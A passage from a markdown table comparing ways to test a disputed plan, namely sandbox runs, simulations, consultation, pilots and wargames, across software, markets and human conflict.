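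| Software | A sandbox run, because the real code runs in it | Asking can reveal what a change is for and which outside systems depend on it | Test the disputed step on a fresh copy, then release it to a few users |
| Markets | Neither by much; simulation is better at adding up losses and worse at predicting reactions to the plan itself | Asking can suggest how people might respond or take advantage | Run a pilot in one area, unless news of it would change how people behave |
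| Human conflict | A wargame with an independent opponent, for finding dangerous moves but not for estimating the odds of success | Asking produces a list of assumptions for the opponent to attack | Replay the disputed move with other players and umpires, since a small real trial is rarely possible |
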